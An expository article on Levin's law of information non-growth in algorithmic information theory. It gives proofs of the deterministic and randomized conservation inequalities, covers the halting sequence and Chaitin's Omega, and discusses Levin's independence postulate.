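# Levin's law of information non-growth, and what a system can learn about the world without input

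## How information in a single string is measured

Levin's law of information non-growth is a theorem of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin stated the law in 1974. Under the law, processing data, with or without coin flips, cannot increase its information about something else by more than a small constant, except by improbable luck. Ten years later, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin compared attempts to do so to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

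Levin's law resembles an older one from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication. Shannon's version applies to averages over a random source, while Levin's applies to individual objects, such as a particular password or the digits of pi. This difference is important when the goal is to learn a single settled fact.

### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently defined the amount of information in a finite object in the 1960s. This amount is the minimal length of a program that generates the object (Shen, 2014, *Algorithmic information theory*). For a string x of zeros and ones, mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). More precisely, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and then halts.

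A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first 10,000 binary digits of pi also have low complexity, even though they look patternless. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that one fixed program produces the digits of pi forever, so it only needs to be told where to stop. Specifying that for n digits takes roughly log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2).

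The result of 1,000 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can have a complexity below 990 bits. The shortest description can't be much longer than the string either, because a program can always quote the string outright. High complexity is therefore easy to produce, but it is not the same as knowledge, since all the information in the string is about the coin flips.

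A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a special end marker. A self-delimiting program that quotes a 1,000-bit string must also encode the string's length, which adds about 21 bits in the standard code that Grünwald and Vitányi use. The machine can separate two such programs placed one after the other on the input tape, so a program for x followed by a program for y becomes a program for the pair with a fixed number of extra bits. The requirement also ties complexity to probability. If a machine reads its program from a series of coin flips, each program of L bits has probability 2^−L. No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another, so these probabilities never add up to more than 1.

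K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. For example, a LISP program can translate Java programs. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so the complexity of x in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with the languages swapped. The additive constant appears in nearly every statement in the subject. It makes a value such as "K(x) = 137" nearly meaningless for any one string, but it hardly affects claims about long strings.

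The constant can be large if a language has information built into it. A language might, for example, include a 1,000-bit password as a one-letter command, so the password would count as simple in that language. A translator for its programs, written in an ordinary language, would have to contain the password, which makes the constant about 1,000 bits. Anyone measuring the information in a real system therefore has to choose an ordinary language first, and count whatever the designers built in as information the system already holds.

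### What two strings have in common

The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when the machine gets x as free extra input. The joint complexity K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings in a form that keeps them apart. A chain rule connects them, up to an additive constant:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*)

Here x* stands for the shortest program for x. The rule uses x* in the condition because x* supplies both x and K(x), and no algorithm can compute K(x) from x in general. The rule still holds with x in the condition, but only up to an error that can grow like the logarithm of the length. The sharp form, with x*, goes back to Péter Gács in 1974. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call it remarkable that such a rule holds for individual objects and not just on average.

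The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

or, as Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, explains it, the bits one saves by encoding x and y together instead of separately. By the chain rule it also equals K(y) − K(y|x*), the amount by which x shortens the description of y. It is symmetric, so x tells as much about y as y does about x. And it can't fall below zero by more than a constant, since a program for x and a program for y, set end to end, already make a program for the pair.

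Suppose coin flips produce one block of 300 bits and two blocks of 700 bits. Let x be the short block followed by the first long block, and y the short block followed by the second. Each string has 1,000 bits and a complexity of about 1,000. A program that outputs both strings needs to contain the short block only once, so K(x,y) is about 300 + 700 + 700 = 1,700. The mutual information is therefore 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,700 = 300 bits, give or take the small overheads. Someone who has x still needs about 700 bits to get y.

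Reversing the common block in y, or flipping its bits wherever the corresponding digit of pi is a one, would hide the connection from anyone comparing the two strings by eye. The mutual information would still be about 300 bits, because a short program can undo either change.

Two strings can share information even if no block of one appears in the other. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2017) gives the example of a random line and a random point on it, in a finite geometry where every coordinate has n bits. The line is determined by its slope and intercept, so it carries 2n bits. The point has two coordinates, so it also carries 2n bits. But anyone who has the line needs only one coordinate to find the point, so the pair carries 3n bits and the mutual information is n bits.

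Those n bits can be used as a secret key. Suppose Alice has the line and Bob has the point. Alice announces the slope publicly, Bob works out the line through his point with that slope, and both now have the intercept. An eavesdropper who heard only the slope has no information about the intercept. Romashchenko and Zimand proved that for any two strings, mutual information equals, up to a logarithmic error, the length of the longest secret key that their holders can agree on over a public channel, provided both holders know the complexity of each string and of the pair. The holders need to communicate because, as Gács and János Körner showed in 1973, some pairs of strings have a lot of mutual information, but their holders cannot each extract the same string of comparable length on their own.

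### Shannon's version

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, had an engineering problem in view, which was to reproduce at one place a message that someone selected at another. An engineer has to build the equipment before knowing the message, so what counts is the range of possible messages and their probabilities. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

with the sum running over all the values x that X can take. A thousand tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 1,000 bits, and a thousand tosses of a bent coin have less. Entropy is also, to within one bit, the average length of a message about X in the best possible code.

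Shannon mutual information has the same form as the algorithmic kind, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. In the example with the common block, where coin flips produce everything, it is exactly 300 bits.

Suppose now that someone makes a third variable Z out of Y alone, by any rule, possibly with extra coin flips. X might be the state of the weather, Y a set of instrument readings and Z a forecast computed from the readings. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that

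I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof, which Xie, in *Lecture 4*, fits on a single slide, splits the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways. Write I(X;Y|Z) for what Y adds, on average, for somebody who already has Z. The chain rule for mutual information gives both

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Since Z comes from Y alone, it adds nothing about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. This gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

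The two sides are equal when that last term is zero, which means Z keeps all the information in Y about X. In Xie's example, a coin of unknown bias is tossed repeatedly, and the number of heads holds as much information about the bias as the full sequence of tosses. Noise, by contrast, can lose much of the information. If Y is a single bit and Z is a copy of Y that is flipped one time in ten, then by a formula in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, Z retains at most 64% of the information Y had about X.

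### A fact with no alternatives

Entropy is zero exactly when one outcome has probability 1. This makes sense in engineering, since there is no point in sending a message that the receiver can be sure of in advance, but it causes trouble when the object of interest is fixed. If a vault's 1,000-bit password is treated as a fixed string, its entropy is zero, and so is its Shannon mutual information with anything else. By this measure, a photograph of the password gives a burglar no information about it. To get a sensible answer, one has to assign probabilities to all the passwords the owner might have chosen. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, in Shannon's theory, objects that are not random contain no information.

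Treating a password as a random draw is natural, since its owner may well have rolled dice. It is much less natural for a mathematical fact, because there are no possible worlds in which pi has other digits. One can assign subjective probabilities to pi's unknown digits, but the result then depends as much on those probabilities as on pi. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, Kolmogorov accepted the probabilistic definition for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that it could measure the information in a novel, or in a translation of the novel relative to the original.

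The algorithmic definitions need no probability distribution. The vault's password has a complexity of about 1,000 bits whether or not it could have been different, and the photograph shares about 1,000 bits with it. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov set the algorithmic approach beside the combinatorial and probabilistic ones as a third way to define information. However, the algorithmic definitions fix the amount of information only up to an additive constant, and nobody can compute K in general.

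If a program of moderate length can compute the joint probabilities of X and Y, the algorithmic and Shannon measures approximately agree. The average of I(x:y) over the outcomes differs from I(X;Y) by at most about twice the complexity of the distribution. The proof of the data-processing inequality does not carry over as easily, because it uses probabilities and a single string has none. Levin's two conservation inequalities, one for deterministic and one for randomized processing, provide the corresponding result for single strings.

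### The halting sequence

The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that halts if the algorithm predicts it will run for ever, and runs for ever if the algorithm predicts it will halt. Put all programs in a fixed order and write 1 for each that halts and 0 for each that doesn't, and the result is an infinite string called the halting sequence. Every bit has a definite value, with no element of chance, so a Shannon-style account, which needs probabilities, doesn't apply. Yet a single bit of the sequence would settle Goldbach's conjecture, because one of the programs tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The halting problem also makes K(x) uncomputable.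 One can run all the programs shorter than the best one found so far and wait for one of them to print x, but some will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

### Closed systems

A closed system here consists of a starting program, its stored data and a private supply of random bits, and it receives nothing further from outside. It may run for any length of time and rewrite itself. The target is the string it is supposed to learn about, such as a password, the halting sequence or a description of what its designers want. Its starting information is the algorithmic mutual information between its initial state and the target. The formula with three complexities does not apply directly to an infinite target like the halting sequence, but Levin extended the definition to cover that case.

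A sealed computer stores the first 300 bits of the vault's random 1,000-bit password and nothing else about it. It therefore starts with about 300 bits of information about the password. It can guess the other 700 bits by tossing coins, but the chance of getting them all right is 2^−700. If a clerk later types in 100 more bits of the password, the computer has about 400, but it was not sealed while the clerk was typing.

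This way of measuring information is harder to accept for other targets. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues write that Shannon's theory and the algorithmic theory both appear to imply that AlphaZero learnt next to nothing, and they think this conclusion clearly misses something. They raise the same puzzle about mathematicians who derive new knowledge from axioms without external input. In such cases we need to distinguish the information the system had about its target at the start, the information it later received through some channel, and the information that computation only converted into a form the system could use. We can then ask what a system that receives no new input can still learn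 about the world, including what the people who built it value.

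## Levin's theorem and its proof

### Kolmogorov's first definition

Levin's law depends on having the right measure of shared information, and the first measure anyone proposed does not obey it. In 1965 Kolmogorov defined the information that a string b conveys about a string a as

K(a) − K(a|b)

which is the number of bits that b saves in describing a. His illustration was a map. It conveys a lot about a region of the earth's surface, although the fine structure of its paper and ink has nothing to do with the fine structure of the ground.

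Kolmogorov's definition is very close to mutual information, which equals K(a) − K(a|b*), where b* is the shortest program for b. The main difference is that Kolmogorov conditioned on b itself instead of b*. This matters because b* also supplies K(b). (He also allowed programs that are not self-delimiting, but ruling those out does not fix the problem.)

Let x be a string of n bits and let k = K(x). Writing k down takes about log n bits. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, gives a result from 1974 on how little x may help in finding k: for every n, some string x of n bits has

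K(k|x) ≥ log n − log log n − c

where c is a fixed constant. For a million-bit string this comes to about 16 bits, less the constant, out of the 20 or so that it takes to write k.

By the 1965 formula, x conveys K(x) − K(x|x) bits about itself, which is K(x) up to a constant. About the pair (x,k) it conveys K(x,k) − K(x,k|x) bits. The first term equals K(x), for a reason given below, and the second equals K(k|x). So x conveys less about the pair than about x alone, and the difference can be close to log n bits. If we store the pair as a string of 2n bits, with x in the first half and k, padded with zeros, in the second, then deleting the second half increases how much x conveys about the string. This illustrates Levin's remark that the law fails for the 1965 formula even when the processing consists of cutting off half of a string.

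The formula is also asymmetric. For the same x and k, Gács's estimates imply that x conveys at most about 3 log log n bits about k, while k conveys close to log n bits about x, which is far more for very long strings.

If b is processed and a is left alone, the formula's value cannot rise by more than a constant, because a program that has b can recompute whatever the processing produced. The value can rise by more than that only when a changes. But a law about what two strings share should hold whichever string is processed, and it should not allow more information about part of a target than about the whole.

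Levin pointed out in 1984 that errors of log n bits are negligible compared with complexity itself but can exceed the mutual information, which is a difference between complexities and may be close to zero. These errors also grow without limit as strings get longer, so they leave no finite bound for infinite sequences.

### The repair

By 1970 Kolmogorov and Levin had shown that the 1965 formula agrees with a symmetric expression to within about the logarithm of the complexity. Levin's *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability* (1974) then replaced Kolmogorov's definition with a new one. For finite strings, the new definition is I(a:b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b), as in the previous section, with self-delimiting programs used throughout.

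The new definition works because of a lemma by Gács:

K(x,K(x)) = K(x)

up to a constant. To prove it, take a shortest program for x. Running the program gives x, and counting its bits gives K(x). The same program, with a fixed number of extra instructions, therefore prints both. The extra number k, which can be so hard to compute from x, costs nothing to anyone who describes x in the shortest way.

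Conversely, someone who has x and K(x) can recover a shortest program for x by running all programs of length K(x) in parallel until one of them prints x. So x* and the pair (x,K(x)) contain the same information. The proofs below use the sharp form of the chain rule, which depends on this equivalence.

The example that broke the 1965 formula is not a problem for the new definition. The mutual information between the pair (x,k) and x is K(x,k) + K(x) − K(x,k), since adding a second copy of x to the pair doesn't change its complexity. This equals K(x), which is also the mutual information of x with itself, so deleting k doesn't change the mutual information with x.

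With this repair, x shares with k all the information that k contains, because Gács's lemma gives I(x:k) = K(x) + K(k) − K(x,k) = K(k). Yet, oddly, for some x no short program computes k from x. Mutual information is therefore an upper limit on what computation can extract from a string, and short programs cannot always reach that limit.

### Deterministic processing

Let f be any function that a program can compute. The deterministic conservation inequality states that, for all strings x and y for which f(x) exists,

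I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c

where c depends on f but not on x or y. The proof that Levin gave in 1984 has two steps. Write z for f(x), and ignore additive constants for the moment.

The proof first shows that x and the pair (x,z) carry the same information, up to a constant. A program given x can compute z and output the pair, and a program given the pair can discard z. Replacing x with the pair therefore changes each complexity in the formula by at most a constant, so I(x:y) = I((x,z):y) up to a constant.

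The second step is that dropping x from the pair cannot add information about y. This holds for any three strings, whether or not one is computed from another, and it is exactly where the 1965 formula fails. Consider a program that prints x, y and z. It starts with z*, which gives z. Then comes the shortest program that produces x from z*, and after it the shortest program that produces y from z*. The total length is K(z) + K(x|z*) + K(y|z*). By the chain rule, K(x|z*) is K(x,z) − K(z) and K(y|z*) is K(y,z) − K(z), so

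K(x,y,z) ≤ K(x,z) + K(y,z) − K(z)

Now put this into the definition of mutual information:

I((x,z):y) = K(x,z) + K(y) − K(x,y,z) ≥ K(y) + K(z) − K(y,z) = I(z:y)

The two steps together give I(f(x):y) ≤ I((x,f(x)):y) = I(x:y), which is the theorem.

The size of the constant comes from the first step. For any z, whether or not it is computed from x, the definition gives

I((x,z):y) − I(x:y) = [K(x,z) − K(x)] − [K(x,y,z) − K(x,y)]

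The second bracket cannot be negative by more than a constant, since a program that prints three strings can easily be made to print two of them. The first bracket equals K(z|x*) by the chain rule. So adding z to x adds at most K(z|x*) bits of information about anything. If z is f(x), a program for f is enough to produce z once x* has produced x, so K(z|x*) is at most K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. Therefore

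I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that is now the same for every f, x and y. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, proved the bound in this form. They also proved a two-sided version, in which a second function g processes y and the bound grows by K(g).

The bound needs the term K(f) because a function can print a password whatever its input. Its output then has full information about the password, even if its input had none. But the program for f contains the password, so K(f) is at least as large as the apparent gain. The term causes no difficulty for a closed system, because the system's program is part of its initial state. Anything the program contains about the target already counts as starting information, and f is only the fixed machine that runs the program.

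### Processing with coin flips

A program that tosses coins may produce the target by luck, so no inequality can hold for every outcome. Levin's second inequality instead limits the average over outcomes.

To state and prove it we need the quantity m(x) = 2^−K(x), and m(x,y) = 2^−K(x,y) for pairs. Since K is the length of a self-delimiting program, the values of m add up to no more than 1. They are also, up to a constant factor, the largest such weights. If some program can approximate a set of weights from below, and the weights add up to at most 1, then each weight is at most a constant times m. This covers every probability distribution that a program can compute. Two further facts follow, with c standing for a constant that may differ from line to line:

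m(x) · m(z) ≤ c · m(x,z)

Σ m(x,z) ≤ c · m(x), with the sum over all z

The first holds because the products m(x)m(z) are weights on pairs that add up to at most 1. The second holds because its left-hand side assigns a weight to each single string x.

These facts also supply the harder half of the chain rule, the claim that K(y|x*) is no more than K(x,y) − K(x). Someone who has x* has x and K(x), and can give each y the weight 2^K(x) · m(x,y). By the second fact these weights add up to at most a constant. They are therefore at most a constant times 2^−K(y|x*), and taking logarithms gives the claim. (A program fed a wrong value for K(x) might produce weights with too large a sum, so Levin's construction stops adding before that happens.)

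In terms of m, the definition of mutual information becomes

2^I(x:y) = m(x,y) / (m(x) · m(y))

Suppose now that a program holding x draws a string z of random bits from a computable distribution φ. The randomized conservation inequality states that the average of 2^I((x,z):y), over the draw of z, is at most

c · 2^I(x:y)

For the proof, write the average out as a sum over z:

Σ φ(z) · m(x,y,z) / (m(x,z) · m(y))

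Since φ is computable, φ(z) ≤ c · m(z). By the first fact, m(z)/m(x,z) ≤ c/m(x). The whole sum is therefore at most c/(m(x)m(y)) times Σ m(x,y,z), and by the second fact that sum is at most c · m(x,y). This gives a bound of c · m(x,y)/(m(x)m(y)), or c · 2^I(x:y).

The constant depends on how complex φ is, but not on x, y or the outcome. The same argument works if the program biases its coins according to x, with the conditional weight 2^−K(z|x) in place of m(z). After the coin flips, whatever the program does with x and z is deterministic, so the first inequality applies.

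It follows that a large gain is rare. Call the gain the difference I((x,z):y) − I(x:y). The average of 2 to the power of the gain is at most c. If the gain were k or more with probability p, this average would be at least p · 2^k, so

p ≤ c · 2^−k

The chance of gaining k bits by luck is therefore at most about 2^−k. Levin's inequality for the average is slightly stronger than this bound. For example, if a gain of exactly k bits had probability 2^−(k+1) for every k from zero up, the bound would hold, but the average would be infinite, which the inequality rules out.

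Gács and colleagues also proved a version for single outcomes, which shows why a large gain by luck is so unlikely. Suppose a random process turns x into z, and z has d more bits of information about the target y than x had. Then the universal weight of z given both x* and y is at least 2^d times its weight given x* alone, up to a constant factor. An outcome that adds a lot of information about y is therefore much easier to produce for a machine that already has y. The weights of all outcomes for that machine add up to at most 1, so the outcomes that add a lot of information can have only a small total weight for a machine without y.

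### A random password of 100 bits

Suppose a password consists of 100 coin flips and a sealed program starts with no information about it. The program may toss any number of its own coins. If a short fixed routine can read the password out of the program's memory when it finishes, then by the deterministic inequality the memory has about 100 bits of information about the password. The chance of this is at most about 2^−100, or one in 10^30, times the constant. A blind guess, made by printing 100 coin flips, succeeds with probability exactly 2^−100. So no strategy improves on a blind guess by more than a constant factor, and the factor would be the same for a password of 1,000 bits.

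Given enough time, the program could also print all 2^100 possible passwords in order, including the right one. But a very short program can generate the whole list, so the list has almost no information about this password or any other. Picking out the correct line takes 100 bits of information that the program doesn't have.

The same limit applies to partly correct guesses. A typical guess agrees with the password in about 50 of the 100 positions, but this gives no information about the password, because listing the positions where they agree takes about as many bits as the password itself. If a guess agrees in 75 positions, there are about 2^78 ways to choose the 25 wrong ones, so someone who has the guess can describe the password in about 78 bits, plus a few to give the number of errors. The guess therefore contains somewhat less than 22 bits of information about the password. The chance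 that a random guess has at least 75 correct positions is about one in 3.5 million, which is close to 2^−22. Even when this happens, the program cannot identify the guess as a good one.

### A program that rewrites itself

The deterministic inequality allows a small constant increase each time a function is applied. If it is applied separately to each step of a program that rewrites its own code 10^18 times, the total allowed increase could be 10^18 times that constant, which would make the bound useless.

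The way out is to treat the entire run as one function. Let s be the initial state of the machine, including the program and all its data, and let F(s,t) be the state after t steps. The rule F is fixed, because it only describes how the hardware gets from one state to the next. When the program rewrites itself it changes the state, but it does not change F. The function that takes s to the state after t steps is therefore F with one number filled in, and its complexity is at most K(t) plus a constant. So

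I(F(s,t):y) ≤ I(s:y) + K(t) + O(1)

The bound grows only by the complexity of the step count, however many times the program has rewritten itself. By the standard estimate in Grünwald and Vitányi, K(t) is at most log t + 2 log log t plus a constant. For t near 10^18, log t is about 60 and log log t is about 6, which gives roughly 72 bits. Most step counts of that size have a complexity between about 60 and 75 bits, but 10^18 itself has a much lower complexity because a few symbols describe it.

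These bits come from whoever stops the machine. Imagine a program that does nothing but count upwards from zero, one number per step. It has no information about a given 59-bit password, although its counter will pass through that number within 10^18 steps. If a person who knows the password switches the machine off at that moment, the counter shows the password and the machine's memory has 59 bits of information about it. The person supplied all 59 by choosing when to stop. If the program decides for itself when to halt, its final state depends on s alone and the K(t) term disappears. (Processes that never halt need separate treatment.)

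The result changes little if the program can flip coins. We can treat all the random bits it will ever use as a single draw at the start and apply the randomized inequality once. The chance of gaining k bits of information by luck over the whole run is then about 2^−k, however many decisions used the coins.

None of this depends on how fast the machine is or how well it uses its steps. The inequalities cap the information about the target in the machine's memory, but they don't measure how much work it takes to put that information into a convenient form.

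### Infinite sequences

Some targets, such as the halting sequence, are infinite, and K of an infinite sequence is usually infinite. The mutual information of two infinite sequences α and β can't be defined as the largest mutual information between their first n bits over all n, as Vereshchagin (2019) explains in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*. The first n bits of any sequence determine n, so two prefixes of the same length always share the information in n, which grows without limit. Even two all-zero sequences would therefore have infinite mutual information. Comparing prefixes of equal length is also arbitrary, since inserting a zero after every bit of α doubles the length of each prefix without changing the information in α.

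Levin's definition of 1974 considers all pairs of finite strings x and y, and charges for the cost of getting x out of α and y out of β:

I(α:β) = log Σ 2^(I(x:y) − K(x|α) − K(y|β))

Here K(x|α) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can look up any bit of α. A pair of strings makes a large contribution if they have a lot in common and short programs can extract one from α and the other from β. The prefixes of two all-zero sequences are no longer a problem, because specifying each prefix takes as many bits as the prefix contributes. If α and β are finite strings followed by zeros, in a code that marks where each string ends, the formula gives the ordinary mutual information up to a constant.

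The deterministic inequality carries over in almost the same form. Suppose a machine A reads α and writes an infinite sequence A(α). Then

I(A(α):β) ≤ I(α:β) + K(A) + O(1)

If a program can compute a string from A(α), a modified program can compute the same string from α by running A whenever it needs a bit of A(α). The modification adds at most K(A) bits to the program, so each term in the sum is at most about 2^K(A) times as large for A(α) as for α.

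In the randomized version, a machine starts with a sequence ρ and receives a random sequence ω, drawn from a distribution that a program with access to ρ can compute. The average of 2^I((ρ,ω):α) is then at most a constant times 2^I(ρ:α). In Vereshchagin's proof, adding ω changes only one factor in each term of the sum, from 2^−K(x|ρ) to 2^−K(x|ρ,ω). It is therefore enough to show that the average of the new factor over ω is at most a constant times the old one. For every ω, the new factors add up to at most 1 over all x, so their averages do too. A program with access to ρ can also approximate these averages from below. The bound follows because 2^−K(x|ρ) is, up to a constant factor, the largest set of weights with these two properties. Levin's definition uses a sum over pairs of strings rather than the best single pair because one can exchange an average with a sum but not with a maximum.

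Levin published both infinite versions in 1974 without proofs. In 1984 he proved the finite versions, along with a conservation law for a different and larger measure of information in infinite sequences. Proofs of some other properties of the 1974 measure appeared over the years, but Vereshchagin published the first proof of the randomized inequality in 2019. Vereshchagin also had to specify that the constant must depend on the program that computes the distribution, because Levin had not said what it depends on.

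Vereshchagin's paper contains two more results that clarify the definition. The first is that if a program p computes α, then α has at most K(p) bits of information about any sequence, up to a constant. For example, the digits of pi go on forever, but their information about any sequence is limited by the length of a short program that computes them. The second is that the converse is false, because some sequences that no program computes still have bounded information about every other sequence.

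The other result concerns a finite string u and an infinite sequence β. Levin's measure is never more than a constant below the obvious one, K(u) − K(u|β), which is the number of bits that access to β saves in describing u. It can be larger by about a logarithm, for the same reason that the 1965 formula failed. The two agree whenever access to β is enough to solve the halting problem. If the target is the halting sequence, a closed system's starting information is therefore the number of bits that access to that sequence saves in describing the system's initial state.

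## The halting sequence and the independence postulate

### Ten bits for 1,024 programs

The halting sequence contains far less information than its length suggests. If we know that exactly 611 of the first 1,024 programs eventually stop, we can run all 1,024 in parallel until 611 have stopped. We then know that the rest will run forever. If at least one program never stops, the count is at most 1,023, so the 10 bits needed to write it determine all 1,024 answers.

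In the same way, an n-bit number determines which of the first 2^n programs halt. Levin credits Janis Barzdin with a closely related observation from 1968, that it is enough to know which halting program is slowest. Running that program until it halts shows how long to run the others, and identifying it among 2^n programs also takes n bits. For the first 2^30 programs, about a billion, 30 bits determine a table of answers that would fill 134 megabytes.

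No other scheme can shorten the description much further. Samuel Epstein (2022), in *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate*, puts the complexity of the first 2^n halting bits between n and n + K(n), up to constants. The upper limit is the length of a description that gives n and the number of these programs that halt. The lower limit holds because programs are listed in order of length, so the first 2^n include every program shorter than n bits. Someone who has the halting bits can run only the programs that halt, collect their outputs and print the first string that is missing. That string has a complexity of at least n, so the halting bits must have a complexity of at least about n.

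The n bits are hard to use because no computable function of n gives an upper limit on the wait for the last program to halt. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running every program for that long and concluding that any still running will never halt.

The count is also hard to obtain. By Levin's inequality for randomized processing, a program that starts with no information about halting has a chance of at most about 2^−n of producing it. The program also could not verify a correct guess. If the guess is too high, the program waits forever for another halt. If it is too low, another program will eventually halt, but until then the guess cannot be distinguished from a correct one.

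### The halting probability

A number called Ω contains the same information without the padding. Feed a machine coin flips as its program, and Ω is the probability that it halts. Each halting program p contributes 2^−|p|, where |p| is its length in bits, so

Ω = Σ 2^−|p|

with the sum running over all self-delimiting programs that halt. The value depends on the programming language. Gregory Chaitin published what Levin thinks was probably the first discussion of its randomness, in 1975, and it usually bears Chaitin's name.

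Suppose the first three binary digits of Ω are 0.101, so that Ω lies between 0.625 and 0.75. If we run all programs in parallel and add each one's contribution to a running total when it stops, the total eventually reaches 0.625. Any program of three bits or fewer that is still running then will never stop, because it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to 0.75 or more. By the same argument, the first m digits of Ω determine whether each program of up to m bits stops.

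Those m digits have a complexity of at least m, up to a constant. They are therefore as incompressible as coin flips, although a short definition determines them all. Conversely, anyone with access to the halting sequence can compute Ω to any precision. A closed system that starts with the first 100 digits in memory has somewhat less than 100 bits of initial information about halting, since a few of its bits only encode the number of digits.

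### A list that nobody can call complete

A program can produce ever better approximations to Ω from below, and each digit eventually stops changing. Vereshchagin gives an example in which a machine that keeps running does, in one sense, obtain the information after all.

A machine takes a number n as input, prints it, then runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, adding each program's output to a list when that program stops. Eventually the last halting program stops and the list is complete, although the machine keeps running. The complete list contains every string of complexity at most n, so the first string missing from it has complexity above n. The list must therefore contain about n bits of information. Nearly all of this information is about halting, because someone with access to the halting sequence could write out the list knowing only n. Yet the machine's input contained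 only about log n bits of information.

Levin's deterministic inequality does not cover this machine, because it neither stops nor writes an infinite output. If we stop it after t steps, the inequality applies again, and the machine can have gained at most K(t) bits. Suppose the list becomes complete at step T. Anyone who knows n and any number t of at least T can run the machine for t steps and get the complete list, so every such t has

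K(t) ≥ n − K(n) − c

For n = 1,000, this means that every step number after completion takes nearly 1,000 bits to describe, so the missing information is in knowing when to stop. Waiting 10^(10^100) steps is not enough, because that number has a short description and so comes before T.

Machines that keep revising an answer, and settle on it without ever announcing that they have, compute what mathematicians call limit-computable functions. For such a function B, Epstein (2013), in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, proved that

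I(B(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + I((x,y);H) + c

where H is the halting sequence and I((x,y);H) is the number of bits that access to H saves in describing the pair. Epstein calls a string exotic if access to H saves many bits in describing it, and only exotic strings can break conservation here.

The proof multiplies each weight m(x,y) = 2^−K(x,y) from the previous section by 2 to the power of the gain, I(B(x):y) − I(x:y). Epstein shows that the products still add up to at most a constant, and a program with access to H can approximate them from below. Each product is therefore at most a constant times 2^−K(x,y|H), the largest weight of that kind. Dividing by m(x,y) and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

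The extra term depends on the input and target together, so an exotic target is enough to break conservation even if the input is ordinary, as in Vereshchagin's example, where the input is just a number. If the target is a password made of coin flips, however, and the machine's initial state is ordinary, the extra term is almost certainly small, so running forever gives the machine no advantage in learning the password.

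### The postulate

These theorems are about programs and coin flips. Applying them to the physical world requires assuming that no physical process can do better than programs and coin flips. Levin stated this assumption as the independence postulate.

In the 1984 version, R is a reference to a physical process that generates one string, and P is a mathematical property that specifies another. Levin postulated that the two strings share fewer than |R| + |P| bits. The reference might be a library citation for a book, and the property might be "the first sequence that no program shorter than 10^10 bits can generate". In the 2013 version, an n-bit mathematical statement defines a string X, and a k-bit set of instructions, such as an internet address, is enough to locate a string Y in the physical world. Then

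I(X:Y) < k + n + c

for a small constant c. X and Y may each contain far more than k + n + c bits, but they have very little in common.

The postulate's bound has to include both the length of the physical address and the length of the mathematical statement. A library with every possible 100-bit string, one to a shelf, has a copy of the first 100 binary digits of Ω, but giving the right shelf number takes 100 bits. Similarly, a mathematical statement can contain the full text of a physical book if it is as long as the book.

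Levin's main example compares all the mathematics ever published with the set of true statements of arithmetic. If the published truths follow from a few axioms, a short program could print them all, so they have little information about the truths that the axioms leave open. Levin jokes that this hardly matters, since the truths of arithmetic have little information about the stock market.

If X and Y are the same string, the postulate becomes what Levin calls a finitary version of Church's thesis. A string that is easy to locate must have a program nearly as short as any mathematical definition of it. The first m digits of Ω have a definition of about log m bits but no program much shorter than m bits. In *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics*, Epstein (2023) concludes that any instructions for finding these digits in nature must take at least about m bits, minus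 a multiple of log m. A cube as wide as the observable universe has room for about 2^355 transistor-sized cells, so 355 bits can name any one of them. Epstein allows a generous thousand bits, and infers that a string with no address shorter than that does not exist.

The postulate also applies to machines that settle in the limit. If the machine's initial state and its target are both physical strings with short addresses, the pair has little information about halting, so the extra term in Epstein's theorem is small. Under the postulate, a machine that never signals that its answer is final has no real advantage in learning about the physical world, even though it can learn about halting.

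### Levin's argument

Levin says that nobody can prove the postulate, because the physical world is not a mathematical object. The argument for it is inductive. Scientists explain a complicated process by reducing it to simpler ones, using deterministic rules and random events. The conservation inequalities imply that neither the rules nor the events can add information about a target, except by improbable luck. So if a complicated process produces a lot of information about halting, one of the simpler processes must already have had it. If we keep reducing, we either find no source or reach an elementary process that has the information and cannot be explained further.

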